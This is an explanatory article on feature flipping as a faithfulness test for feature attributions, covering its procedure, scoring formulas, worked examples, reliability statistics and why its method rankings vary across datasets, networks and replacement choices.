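# Feature flipping as a test of feature attributions, and why its scores vary across datasets and methods

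## What does feature flipping measure?

Feature flipping is a test of feature attributions, which explain a machine learning model's output for one particular input by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. An evaluator removes the features an attribution ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the model's output changes. If the output drops sharply after the first few removals, the attribution identified features the model relied on. For images, the test is usually called pixel flipping. The deletion test, common in computer vision, is closely related.

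Researchers use feature-flipping scores to rank attribution methods. The scores vary a great deal between inputs, datasets, models and methods, so a ranking found in one setting often doesn't hold in another. Some of that variation comes from seemingly minor details of the flipping procedure.

### Attributions, and why nobody can mark them directly

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neural network that predicts the strength of a concrete sample from its ingredients and age. For one sample, the network predicts low strength. The attribution shows that the sample's low cement content and young age lower the prediction, while its large share of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. For an image, the features are pixels, and researchers display the attribution as a heatmap, or saliency map.

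Five families of attribution method come up again and again:

- Gradient-based methods score a feature by how much a tiny change in it would move the output. A common variant, Gradient × Input, multiplies that sensitivity by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the actual input.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until it reaches the input features.
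- SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory: a feature's average effect on the output when it joins each possible subset of the other features.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input and reads the contributions off its weights.

These methods disagree, often visibly. On the same photographs, Integrated Gradients produces fine speckle with positive and negative pixels side by side, while occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the drop in output, marks only rough regions. Usually nobody can check which is right. Samek and colleagues point out that an expert would have to understand how the network decides before writing down the correct attribution, and the attribution was supposed to provide that understanding.

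Human judgment is an unreliable way to check an attribution. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, found that a network treats the blank area to the left of a handwritten 3 as evidence that the digit is not an 8. An evaluator who expected only the ink to be relevant would give a good attribution a low score. Satisfying formal axioms isn't enough either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that giving every pixel the same score satisfies several of the proposed axioms but is useless. The features that matter are known for some artificial tasks, but not for photographs or spreadsheets. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered 10,000 images of simple objects on a plain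 grey surface and asked questions about them, so that they knew which objects mattered for each answer.

Feature flipping tests an attribution by its consequences. It is one way to measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually uses. The different measures are not interchangeable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

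### The procedure and where it came from

The test runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution for one input and sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the top feature, or the top batch. In practice this means overwriting it with a replacement value such as zero, the mean or random noise, since most models cannot accept a gap.
3. Run the unchanged model on the altered input and record its output.
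4. Remove the next feature, leaving the earlier ones out, and continue until a fixed share of the features, or all of them, has gone.
5. Plot the output against the share of features removed. This is the flipping curve.
6. Take the area under the curve, and average it over many inputs.

This order of removal is called "most relevant first" (MoRF), and the reverse is "least relevant first" (LeRF). If the attribution is good, removing features in LeRF order should barely change the output until near the end.

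"Flipping" originally meant switching a pixel between black and white. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP in the same paper, worked with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. They coded the two colours as 1 and −1 and removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the network's score for the true digit dropped fast, and many threes turned into eights. The score dropped slowly when they started with pixels whose own scores were close to zero. They also saw that removing parts of photographs would be harder, since a grey box hides a flower well enough but not a grey road.

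Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. They replaced 100 square regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area, with random colours, and repeated each run ten times to even out the randomness. Over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP beat both a gradient-based method and an older technique called deconvolution. Even in this early work, the results depended on the dataset. On MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs, the gradient-based heatmaps at first did clearly better than a random ordering of regions. On SUN397, another collection of scenes, the same method applied to the same classifier did worse than random. Samek and colleagues suggested that this was because the classifier had been trained on MIT Places and the SUN397 images fell outside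 what it had learned.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes pixels in MoRF order, replaces them with a constant value, and scores each image by the area under the curve. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels, most relevant first, so a fast rise and a large area indicate a good attribution.

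In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) named the version for tabular data "feature-flipping" and its score the "area under the flipping curve" (AUFC). They followed the same steps but tracked a model's predictive uncertainty instead of its prediction, as did the wine and digit experiments in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026).

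### Two scores that point in opposite directions

Write *f* for the model's output, *x*⁽⁰⁾ for the original input and *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after *k* of *L* removal steps. With straight lines drawn between the recorded points, the area under the flipping curve for one input is

$$\mathrm{AUFC}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

The score in Samek and colleagues' 2015 paper is the area over the perturbation curve, AOPC, which is the average drop from the starting output:

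$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the mean over all inputs. A good attribution has a low AUFC and a high AOPC under MoRF removal, and the reverse under LeRF removal. To interpret a score such as 0.35, the reader therefore needs to know which area it measures and which end of the ranking was removed first. Names also vary, as AUFC is sometimes called PF-AUC, for instance in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025).

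Suppose a model has four features that contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to an output of 1. Suppose also that removing a feature always lowers the output by exactly its contribution, and that the attribution ranks all four correctly.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| LeRF output | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6875 |

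The AOPC for the MoRF row is (0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.95 + 1) / 5 = 0.65. This differs slightly from one minus the AUFC because AOPC weights all five points equally, while the trapezoid rule gives the two end points half weight.

An area of 0.3125 is the lowest that any ordering of these features can achieve. A random ordering would, on average, give a straight line from 1 to 0, with an area of 0.5. Swapping the top two features in the best ordering would raise the area to 0.3625, and swapping the bottom two would raise it to 0.3375. In an additive model like this one, swapping two neighbours in the best ordering raises the area by the difference between their contributions, divided by the number of steps, so mistakes among features of nearly equal weight barely change the score.

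Feature flipping uses only the order of the attributions, not their sizes. An attribution of 100, 3, 2 and 1 also gets 0.3125, because it puts the features in the same order. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) cites this as one of the standing criticisms of such tests. Checking whether the attribution values themselves are right requires a different test.

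### The gap between the curves

The two areas in the table differ by 0.375, and that difference is a score in its own right. Samek and colleagues proposed it in the appendix to their 2015 paper as the area between perturbation curves. Other researchers call it the degradation score, and Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, call it the symmetric relevance gain. Larger is better. (The 2015 formula divides by *L* + 1 instead of *L*, which gives 0.30 for the same two curves.)

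A crude replacement value that disrupts the model lowers both the MoRF and LeRF curves, so measuring the gap between them removes some of the shared drop. The gap also has a natural zero for uninformative attributions, because Hama and colleagues prove that the expected area between the curves is zero for a random ordering, however the features interact.

### Insertion is not deletion in reverse

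The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the most relevant first. On the four-feature model, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. This is the LeRF row of the table read from right to left, so the area is the same 0.6875. The match holds in general because inserting the top two features, for example, gives the model the same input as LeRF removal of all but the top two. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) relies on this when it treats its removal and generation curves as one sequence of inputs in two directions, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) writes the symmetric relevance gain as insertion minus deletion.

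The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion, so it does not hold for their two scores.

Insertion is not simply a restatement of ordinary (MoRF) deletion. In the four-feature example, the insertion area equals one minus the MoRF deletion area (0.6875 = 1 − 0.3125), but only because the contributions add up. The identity fails once features interact. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area, but the deletion curve in its formula keeps the top-ranked features and drops the others, which makes it LeRF removal.

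An example model has three features, A, B and C. C adds 0.4 to the output by itself. A and B together add 0.6, but only when both are present. The Shapley values are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. Since A and B are interchangeable, there are three orderings to compare.

| Ranking, highest first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.067 |
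| A, C, B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.433 | 0.367 | −0.067 |

The best ranking for deletion is the worst for insertion, because removing A breaks the pair and lowers the output fastest, while restoring A alone does not raise it. The ranking by Shapley value, which puts C first, scores best on insertion and on the gap, but not on deletion. Hama and colleagues prove that sorting features by their Shapley values gives the best possible score for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression, but need not do so when features interact.

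Deletion tests which features are necessary for the model's output, and insertion tests which are sufficient to produce it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones score better on insertion, and uses this to explain why the RISE method does well on one test while the paper's own method leads on the other.

### What the evaluator has to choose

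The formulas leave a good deal open. The studies that built up the test made quite different choices.

| Study | Unit removed | Replacement | Output tracked | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Pixel | Its value times −1 | Score of the digit class | MNIST digits |
| Samek and colleagues (2015) | 9 × 9 region | Random colours | Score of the predicted class | 5,040 images per dataset |
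| Petsiuk and colleagues | Pixel | Constant (deletion), blur (insertion) | Probability of the class | Photographs |
| Bley and colleagues | Table column | Values resampled given the remaining features | Predictive uncertainty | The 100 most uncertain test examples |

The replacement value is the most debated choice, and its effects are large enough to need separate discussion. Tomsett and colleagues observe that papers use several different values, mostly without explaining why they chose them.

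The order of removal has to account for sign, because attributions can be negative. A feature with a strongly negative score counts against the output, so removing it should raise the output. Bley and colleagues remove features in order from the most positive score to the most negative. Sorting by absolute value would mix features that raise the output with features that lower it. Some gradient-based methods give only positive scores, so LeRF removal starts with irrelevant features. With LRP, which also gives negative scores, it starts with features that count against the output.

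Step size and stopping point also affect the score. If the evaluator removes the four example features two at a time, the recorded outputs are 1, 0.2 and 0, and the AUFC rises from 0.3125 to 0.35 with the same model and attribution. Stopping after the first two features lowers the AOPC from 0.65 to 0.43. Published studies differ on both settings. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) occludes one pixel per step, while *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses ten equal steps for the whole image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

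For a classifier, the tracked output may be the probability of a class or its raw score from the preceding layer. The probability also depends on the raw scores of all the other classes, so the two curves can have different shapes. Either way, the class must stay fixed. If the network's prediction changes from 3 to 8 partway through, the curve must still record the output for 3.

Normalisation determines whether scores from different inputs are on the same scale. A model with the same relative contributions but an output of 10 would have an AUFC of 3.125 unless we divide by the starting value. In regression, neither the original output nor the fully altered one need be near zero, so Hama and colleagues measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its end points. The level of the score also varies with the data, even within one study. In the deep-ensemble experiments of Bley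 and colleagues, the method with the best overall average had an AUFC of 0.041 on French electricity prices and 0.396 on a wine dataset. This difference is not enough to conclude that its attributions were ten times better for electricity.

The scores also depend on which inputs are tested. Bley and colleagues tested on the most uncertain examples, which is reasonable because those are the ones whose uncertainty needs explaining. But an average over 100 rows selected this way may not hold for the rest of the table.

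### The assumption behind the test

All of this assumes that removing a feature changes only the information that the feature carried. The worked examples were constructed so that this held, but it can fail in several ways in real models.

Removing a feature may not remove its information. Petsiuk and colleagues decided against blurring small regions in their deletion test because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings, so its output stays high even though the region mattered. The replacement may also add information. If the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain canvas, the classifier may label the image a balloon. In a medical table, a blood sugar of zero describes a patient in mortal danger, so zero isn't a neutral replacement.

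Flipping features may also produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Arras and colleagues warn that the model's predictions may be unreliable on such out-of-distribution inputs. The pixel-flipping experiment in the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues shows how this can make an attribution method look better than it should. Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop in the model's score, but after 10% of the pixels had been flipped, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog had lost most of its score while still looking almost intact. The method had correctly identified pixels the network was sensitive to, but flipping them had in effect created an adversarial example, an input with small changes that fool a network but are barely visible to a person. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that pixel-flipping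 results reflect both the loss of information and the strangeness of images with isolated pixels removed. A flipping curve records only the combined effect of the two.

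## How is the variability of its scores measured?

"High variability" can describe at least five different findings about feature-flipping scores, and each needs its own statistic. Not all of them are evidence against the test. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed several of the statistics from psychological testing, where researchers also must judge a test without knowing the right answers.

| What differs | How researchers measure it | Is it a problem? |
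|---|---|---|
| One method's scores on different inputs | Coefficient of variation | Not by itself |
| Average scores on different datasets | Comparing the averages | Only if someone compares raw scores across datasets |
| The ranking of methods on different inputs | Ranking consistency, Krippendorff's alpha | Yes, for anyone judging the explanation of a single decision |
| The ranking of methods on different datasets or models | Spearman's ρ between the rankings | Yes, for anyone choosing a method from a published benchmark |
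| Scores from different versions of the metric | Internal consistency | Yes |

Variation in scores across inputs is the least worrying kind, because inputs differ in difficulty. A network may recognise one photograph from a single small detail and another from evidence spread across the whole image. The flipping curve for the first photograph will then fall much faster than the curve for the second, even if both attributions are perfect.

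A changing ranking is more serious, though it may be genuine, because an attribution method may explain one network better than other methods do and another network worse. In that case the metric is working, but researchers can't apply its ranking to a new setting.

Disagreement between versions of the metric is harder to justify, because the network, the input and the attribution all stay the same. If the conclusion changes, the test must be the cause.

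### The statistics, worked by hand

Suppose an evaluator scores three attribution methods, P, Q and R, on four inputs. Each score is the area under the flipping curve when the most relevant features are removed first, so lower is better. The brackets show each method's rank on each input.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
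| P | 0.10 (1) | 0.30 (2) | 0.34 (2) | 0.60 (3) | 0.335 | 0.53 |
| Q | 0.12 (2) | 0.28 (1) | 0.36 (3) | 0.56 (1) | 0.330 | 0.48 |
| R | 0.16 (3) | 0.32 (3) | 0.30 (1) | 0.58 (2) | 0.340 | 0.45 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a method's scores over the inputs, divided by their mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The coefficient of variation for Q is 0.158 / 0.330 = 0.48, and the average over the three methods is 0.49. The coefficient depends on which area the evaluator reports. If we report one minus the area for Q, the standard deviation stays at 0.158 but the mean rises to 0.67, so the coefficient halves to 0.24. It also becomes very large when the mean is near zero, which can happen when the score is the gap between two curves.

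The next two statistics both use Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same *n* items. When there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Inter-method reliability compares the methods' scores across inputs. P and Q both have their lowest score on input 1, then 2, 3 and 4, so ρ = 1 between them. R's order has inputs 2 and 3 swapped, which gives two rank differences of 1, so its ρ with each of the other methods is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The average over the three pairs is 0.87.

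Ranking consistency uses the same table in the other direction, comparing how the methods rank on two inputs at a time. The rankings on inputs 1 and 2 agree fairly well (ρ = 0.5), while those on inputs 2 and 3 are in opposite orders (ρ = −1). The average over all six pairs of inputs is −0.25. With many inputs, this average can't fall much below zero because the rankings can't all be the reverse of one another.

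Krippendorff's alpha also measures whether inputs agree on the ranking. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For rankings without ties, we can measure disagreement as the squared difference between two ranks. *D*ₒ is its average over all pairs of ranks that the same method received on different inputs. In the table, the squared differences for these 18 pairs add up to 30, so *D*ₒ = 1.67. *D*ₑ is the average over all 66 pairs among the twelve ranks, regardless of method. Those squared differences add up to 96, so *D*ₑ = 1.45 and α = −0.15. An alpha of 1 would mean that every input ranked the methods identically, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

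Alpha and ranking consistency are nearly equal. Without ties, alpha equals the ranking consistency *r* plus (1 − *r*) divided by the number of ranks in the table. In this example, alpha is −0.25 + 1.25/12 = −0.15. With thousands of inputs the added term is negligible, so readers can compare studies that report alpha with studies that report ranking consistency.

Internal consistency compares two metrics, or two versions of one metric, on the same attributions. Suppose the evaluator rescores P with a different replacement value and gets 0.20, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50. Inputs 2 and 3 have swapped ranks, so ρ = 0.8.

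All of these statistics measure reliability, meaning whether a test gives consistent results, not whether it measures the right thing. For example, a metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1, even though alphabetical order has nothing to do with the quality of the attributions.

### When the scores agree because of the inputs

The worked example has high inter-method reliability (0.87) and no ranking consistency, both because the scores depend mostly on the input. Every method scores low on input 1 and high on input 4. Differences between inputs account for 98% of the variance in the table, and differences between the methods' averages account for less than 0.1%.

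High inter-method reliability is therefore ambiguous. If an image's class score drops sharply as soon as almost any pixels are removed, every attribution method will get a low area on it, and so will a random ordering. Images whose class scores fall more slowly will give all of them higher areas. The methods' scores then rise and fall together across images, even though the metric isn't measuring anything about the attributions.

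Tomsett and colleagues found this pattern in real data. For MoRF removal, average inter-method reliability was between 0.47 and 0.67 among genuine attribution methods. Alpha for the same methods was never above 0.37. Scores also depended on the class of the image. Frogs tended to get better scores than other classes under MoRF removal and worse ones under LeRF removal, which means the network's output dropped further for frogs in both orders.

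Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, treat high inter-method reliability as desirable because it lets an evaluator find images that are hard to explain with any method. Their own metric measures how much of the attribution falls on the pictures of the right class in a mosaic of four, without flipping features. Correlations between methods were highest where all the methods scored badly. Some came close to 1 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, while most were below 0.8 on easier material.

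Low inter-method reliability is also ambiguous. If one method struggles with cluttered photographs and another with dark ones, a good metric should give them uncorrelated scores. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* reports an inter-method reliability of 0.821 for feature flipping on tabular wine data and a much lower value on images of digits. It argues from low agreement between methods that no single metric is enough. That may well be right, but low agreement alone doesn't establish it.

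Ranking consistency and alpha avoid this problem. If an input is hard and adds 0.2 to every method's score, the order of the methods on that input stays the same. These statistics are therefore more useful for comparing methods.

However, ranking consistency and alpha can make a metric look consistent because of one very poor method, even if the metric cannot separate the good ones. If R had scored 0.30 higher on every input, it would always have come last. Inter-method reliability would still be 0.87, but ranking consistency would rise from −0.25 to 0.67 and alpha to 0.69, even though P and Q would still each beat the other on two inputs.

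### Rankings that change from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues were the first to apply these checks to feature flipping in a systematic way. They trained one convolutional network, with 86% accuracy, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ran the test on all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods:

- sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient;
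- Gradient × Input;
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores;
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

They added an edge detector as a baseline. Its output resembles a heatmap but doesn't depend on the network, so a sound metric should rank it low.

They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, and replaced each with either the dataset mean or a random colour. They also tested "faithfulness" in the narrow sense, a metric that changes pixels individually and correlates the drop in output for each with its attribution. The table gives some of their alphas.

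| Metric | Mean, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector | Mean, without it | Random colour, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and many social scientists want 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions. The best value here is 0.48, partly because MoRF removal ranked the edge detector low fairly consistently. Without the edge detector, the value drops to 0.37. Removing more pixels raised alpha in every column. Random colours lowered alpha for MoRF removal, perhaps because they add chance variation, but raised it for LeRF removal, which Tomsett and colleagues found hard to explain.

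They conclude that the metrics will not rank methods consistently on new images. This is true of images taken one at a time, and it matters to a doctor or loan officer who has a single explanation to judge. It's less damaging for averages. A standard result in psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of a ranking averaged over *N* inputs:

$$\frac{Nr}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Even with a ranking consistency *r* of only 0.13, the average ranking over 100 images has a reliability of 0.94. A second random sample of 100 images from the same dataset would probably produce much the same average ranking. Consistent with this, Tomsett and colleagues' scores varied widely from image to image, but the confidence intervals around the averages were almost too narrow to see on their plots. They criticize earlier studies for reporting only the averages.

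Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that one network and one dataset can't establish how consistent feature flipping is in general. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, repeated their analysis with many more methods and metrics on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Alpha was low for most metrics and varied with the dataset. Most metrics had their highest alphas on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes. Image size didn't fully explain the variation, because there was no clear pattern between the medium-sized and the large photographs. Insertion tests had low alphas on almost every dataset. On four tabular datasets, alpha was generally a little higher than on images, but it again differed greatly between datasets.

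The network also affects alpha. In the mosaic experiments of Fresz and colleagues, alpha for the main metric with ResNet-50 reached 0.88 on easily separated classes and 0.71 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the smaller VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. Because alpha depends on the data, the network and the set of methods compared, as well as the metric, a high value in one study doesn't guarantee a high value in another.

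### Versions of the metric that disagree

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best attribution method changed with the replacement value and the removal order, although it should not depend on either. With MoRF removal, Gradient × Input had the best average score when pixels were replaced with the mean, and DeepSHAP had the best when they were replaced with random colours. With LeRF removal, the ranking was roughly reversed, with Gradient × Input last and the edge detector among the best.

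A method that does not use the network cannot be the most faithful, so this result counts against the metric. Tomsett and colleagues explain it partly by flat areas of colour. An edge detector gives low scores to large uniform patches, and replacing those with the mean removes little information that the network uses. The output therefore stays high through many replacements, as it would for a good attribution.

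A good attribution has a high AOPC in one removal order and a low AOPC in the other, so the two scores should be negatively correlated across images if attribution quality drove both. The correlation was instead positive for all four methods and the edge detector, ranging from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Images with a large drop in output in one order tended to have a large drop in the other, which again suggests that the scores depended largely on the image.

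Gevaert and colleagues found the opposite sign, with strong negative correlations between their MoRF and LeRF scores. They concluded that an evaluator could save time by computing only one of the two. Their set-up differed in several ways, including using other networks and tracking the raw class score instead of the probability. Dropping one order looks risky given the CIFAR-10 results.

Gevaert and colleagues were also less concerned about replacement values, and call the versions generally redundant. For MoRF deletion on ImageNet, scores with the mean correlated at 0.87 with scores from blurring and at 0.85 with scores from random values. For insertion, the correlation between scores with the mean and with random values was only 0.54. But these correlations are calculated over images within each method, so shared image difficulty can inflate them. On CIFAR-10, scores from the two replacement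 values correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77, yet the top-ranked methods still differed. An evaluator has to compare the rankings of methods directly to find out whether two versions put the same method first.

### Rankings that change with the dataset and the model

Testing on more images can make an average ranking more stable, but only for the dataset and network tested. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, compared two closely related methods whose ranking changed with the dataset. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT results over several references, which takes more computing time but has a stronger theoretical justification. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better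 on most images for almost all metrics.

How the methods compared with chance also changed with the dataset. On MNIST, most methods clearly beat a random attribution on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, several of these methods, including deconvolution and those that average gradients over noisy copies of the image, did much worse than the rest. The images in both datasets are the same size, and the researchers used the same kind of network for both.

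Gevaert and colleagues used different networks for small, medium and large images, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the model. Duan, Li and colleagues varied the two separately in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. Their 2024 benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six network architectures and four datasets (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet). They tested 13 of the possible pairings of network and dataset, each in both removal orders, for a total of 26 test cases. For each case, they recorded how the network's accuracy fell as pixels were removed, and ranked the eight methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

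They then computed Spearman's ρ between rankings that differed in one respect only, and called a value above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Two random rankings of eight methods would pass this threshold only about once in a hundred tries, so five out of 18 is better than chance, and some of the ranking does carry over. But it's still a poor basis for choosing a method. LRP was the worst of the eight on ImageNet with Inception-v4 under MoRF removal, but did much better on the same dataset with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards, did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but was third from last with VGG-19 on food. Only two correlations between networks were strong, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on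 the food images.

Rankings did hold in one case, between copies of the same network saved during training. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the satellite images and saved copies after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The final ranking differed by a single change from the rankings at 100 and 150 passes, and only slightly more from the one at 50. This is evidence that the changes in ranking across architectures and datasets are not mostly noise, because noise should also have changed the rankings between copies of one network.

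Duan and colleagues responded by combining all 26 rankings into one leaderboard, in which the difference between two methods' scores estimates the log odds that one outranks the other in a test case. Deconvolution came last by a wide margin, with a score of −3.97. Input × Gradient, the same method as Gradient × Input, came first with 2.32, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.07. That lead corresponds to outranking Integrated Gradients in about 56% of test cases, so the leaderboard is much stronger evidence about which method is worst than about which of the top two is better.

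## Why did the scores behave so differently on Wine Quality and MNIST?

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (March 2026), Emily Schiller, Teodor Chiaburu and two colleagues ran feature flipping on the tabular Wine Quality dataset and on MNIST digits. The metric looked reliable on Wine Quality but not on MNIST. They offer two explanations, but no experiment in the paper isolates either one. Judging by their figures, much of the apparent reliability on Wine Quality probably came from including two attribution methods that were bound to do badly. Part of the unreliability on MNIST may have come from dividing by very small numbers that are hard to estimate.

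Both experiments tracked predictive uncertainty, which changes how the scores behave.

### Attributing uncertainty to features

To measure predictive uncertainty, researchers often collect predictions from several versions of a model and see how much they differ. With *K* predictions *y*ₖ and their mean *ȳ*, the uncertainty is the variance

$$s^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\bar{y})^2$$

An uncertainty attribution divides this variance among the input features. Bley and colleagues showed how to compute one from ordinary feature attributions. The evaluator runs an attribution method such as LRP on each of the *K* predictions, then computes the covariance matrix of the results. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature's attribution across the versions of the model, so a feature scores high if its contribution differs greatly between versions. The off-diagonal entries show whether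 two features' attributions rise and fall together. If each attribution adds up to the prediction it explains, the entries of the matrix add up to *s*².

Here is an example with three models and two features.

| | Attribution to A | Attribution to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Variance | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The covariance between A and B is −1.33 and appears twice in the matrix, so the total is 2.67 + 0.67 − 2.67 = 0.67, which matches *s*². The models differ a lot over A, but B cancels much of the difference.

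Schiller and colleagues used only the diagonal, which ranks A first. Bley and colleagues also tried sharing each off-diagonal entry equally between its two features, which would give A a score of 1.33 and B −0.67. The diagonal did better in 27 of their 28 comparisons. They suggest that interactions between features depend on the exact input and so become a poor guide once several features have changed.

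Suppose removing a feature sets its contribution to zero in every model. If we remove A first, *s*² stays at 0.67 and then falls to 0. If we remove B first, *s*² rises to 2.67 before falling to 0, because B no longer offsets the models' differences over A. Dividing by the starting value gives the curves 1, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 0, with areas of 0.75 and 2.25. Removing a feature can therefore raise uncertainty even if the altered input is ordinary, and the area can exceed 1.

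### What the researchers did and found

Schiller and colleagues obtained their *K* predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it on each pass. Dropout switches off neurons, while dropconnect switches off individual weights. They used dropout in all the linear layers but limited dropconnect to the last layer to save computing time.

| | Wine Quality | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 11 measurements | 784 pixels |
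| Task | Regression | Classification |
| Network | Two hidden layers of 50 neurons | Two convolutional blocks, then two linear layers |
| Share switched off | Dropout 0.1, dropconnect 0.3 | Dropout 0.2, dropconnect 0.1 |
| Attribution methods | LRP, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, SHAP, LIME | LRP, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, GradientSHAP |
| Replacement value | Resampled given the other features | Gaussian blur |
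| Uncertainty tracked | Variance of the prediction | Variance of the predicted class's probability |

They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each time holding out a different part for testing. They then drew 100 random inputs from each held-out part. The table gives the average area under the flipping curve, where lower is better. The SHAP column shows Shapley value sampling for Wine Quality and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation, for MNIST.

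| | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality, dropout | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Wine Quality, dropconnect | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| MNIST, dropout | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.745 | – |
| MNIST, dropconnect | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.490 | – |

In the caption to the paper's chart of the MNIST results, dropconnect scores higher than dropout. It scores lower in both the table of scores and the main text, so the caption is probably wrong.

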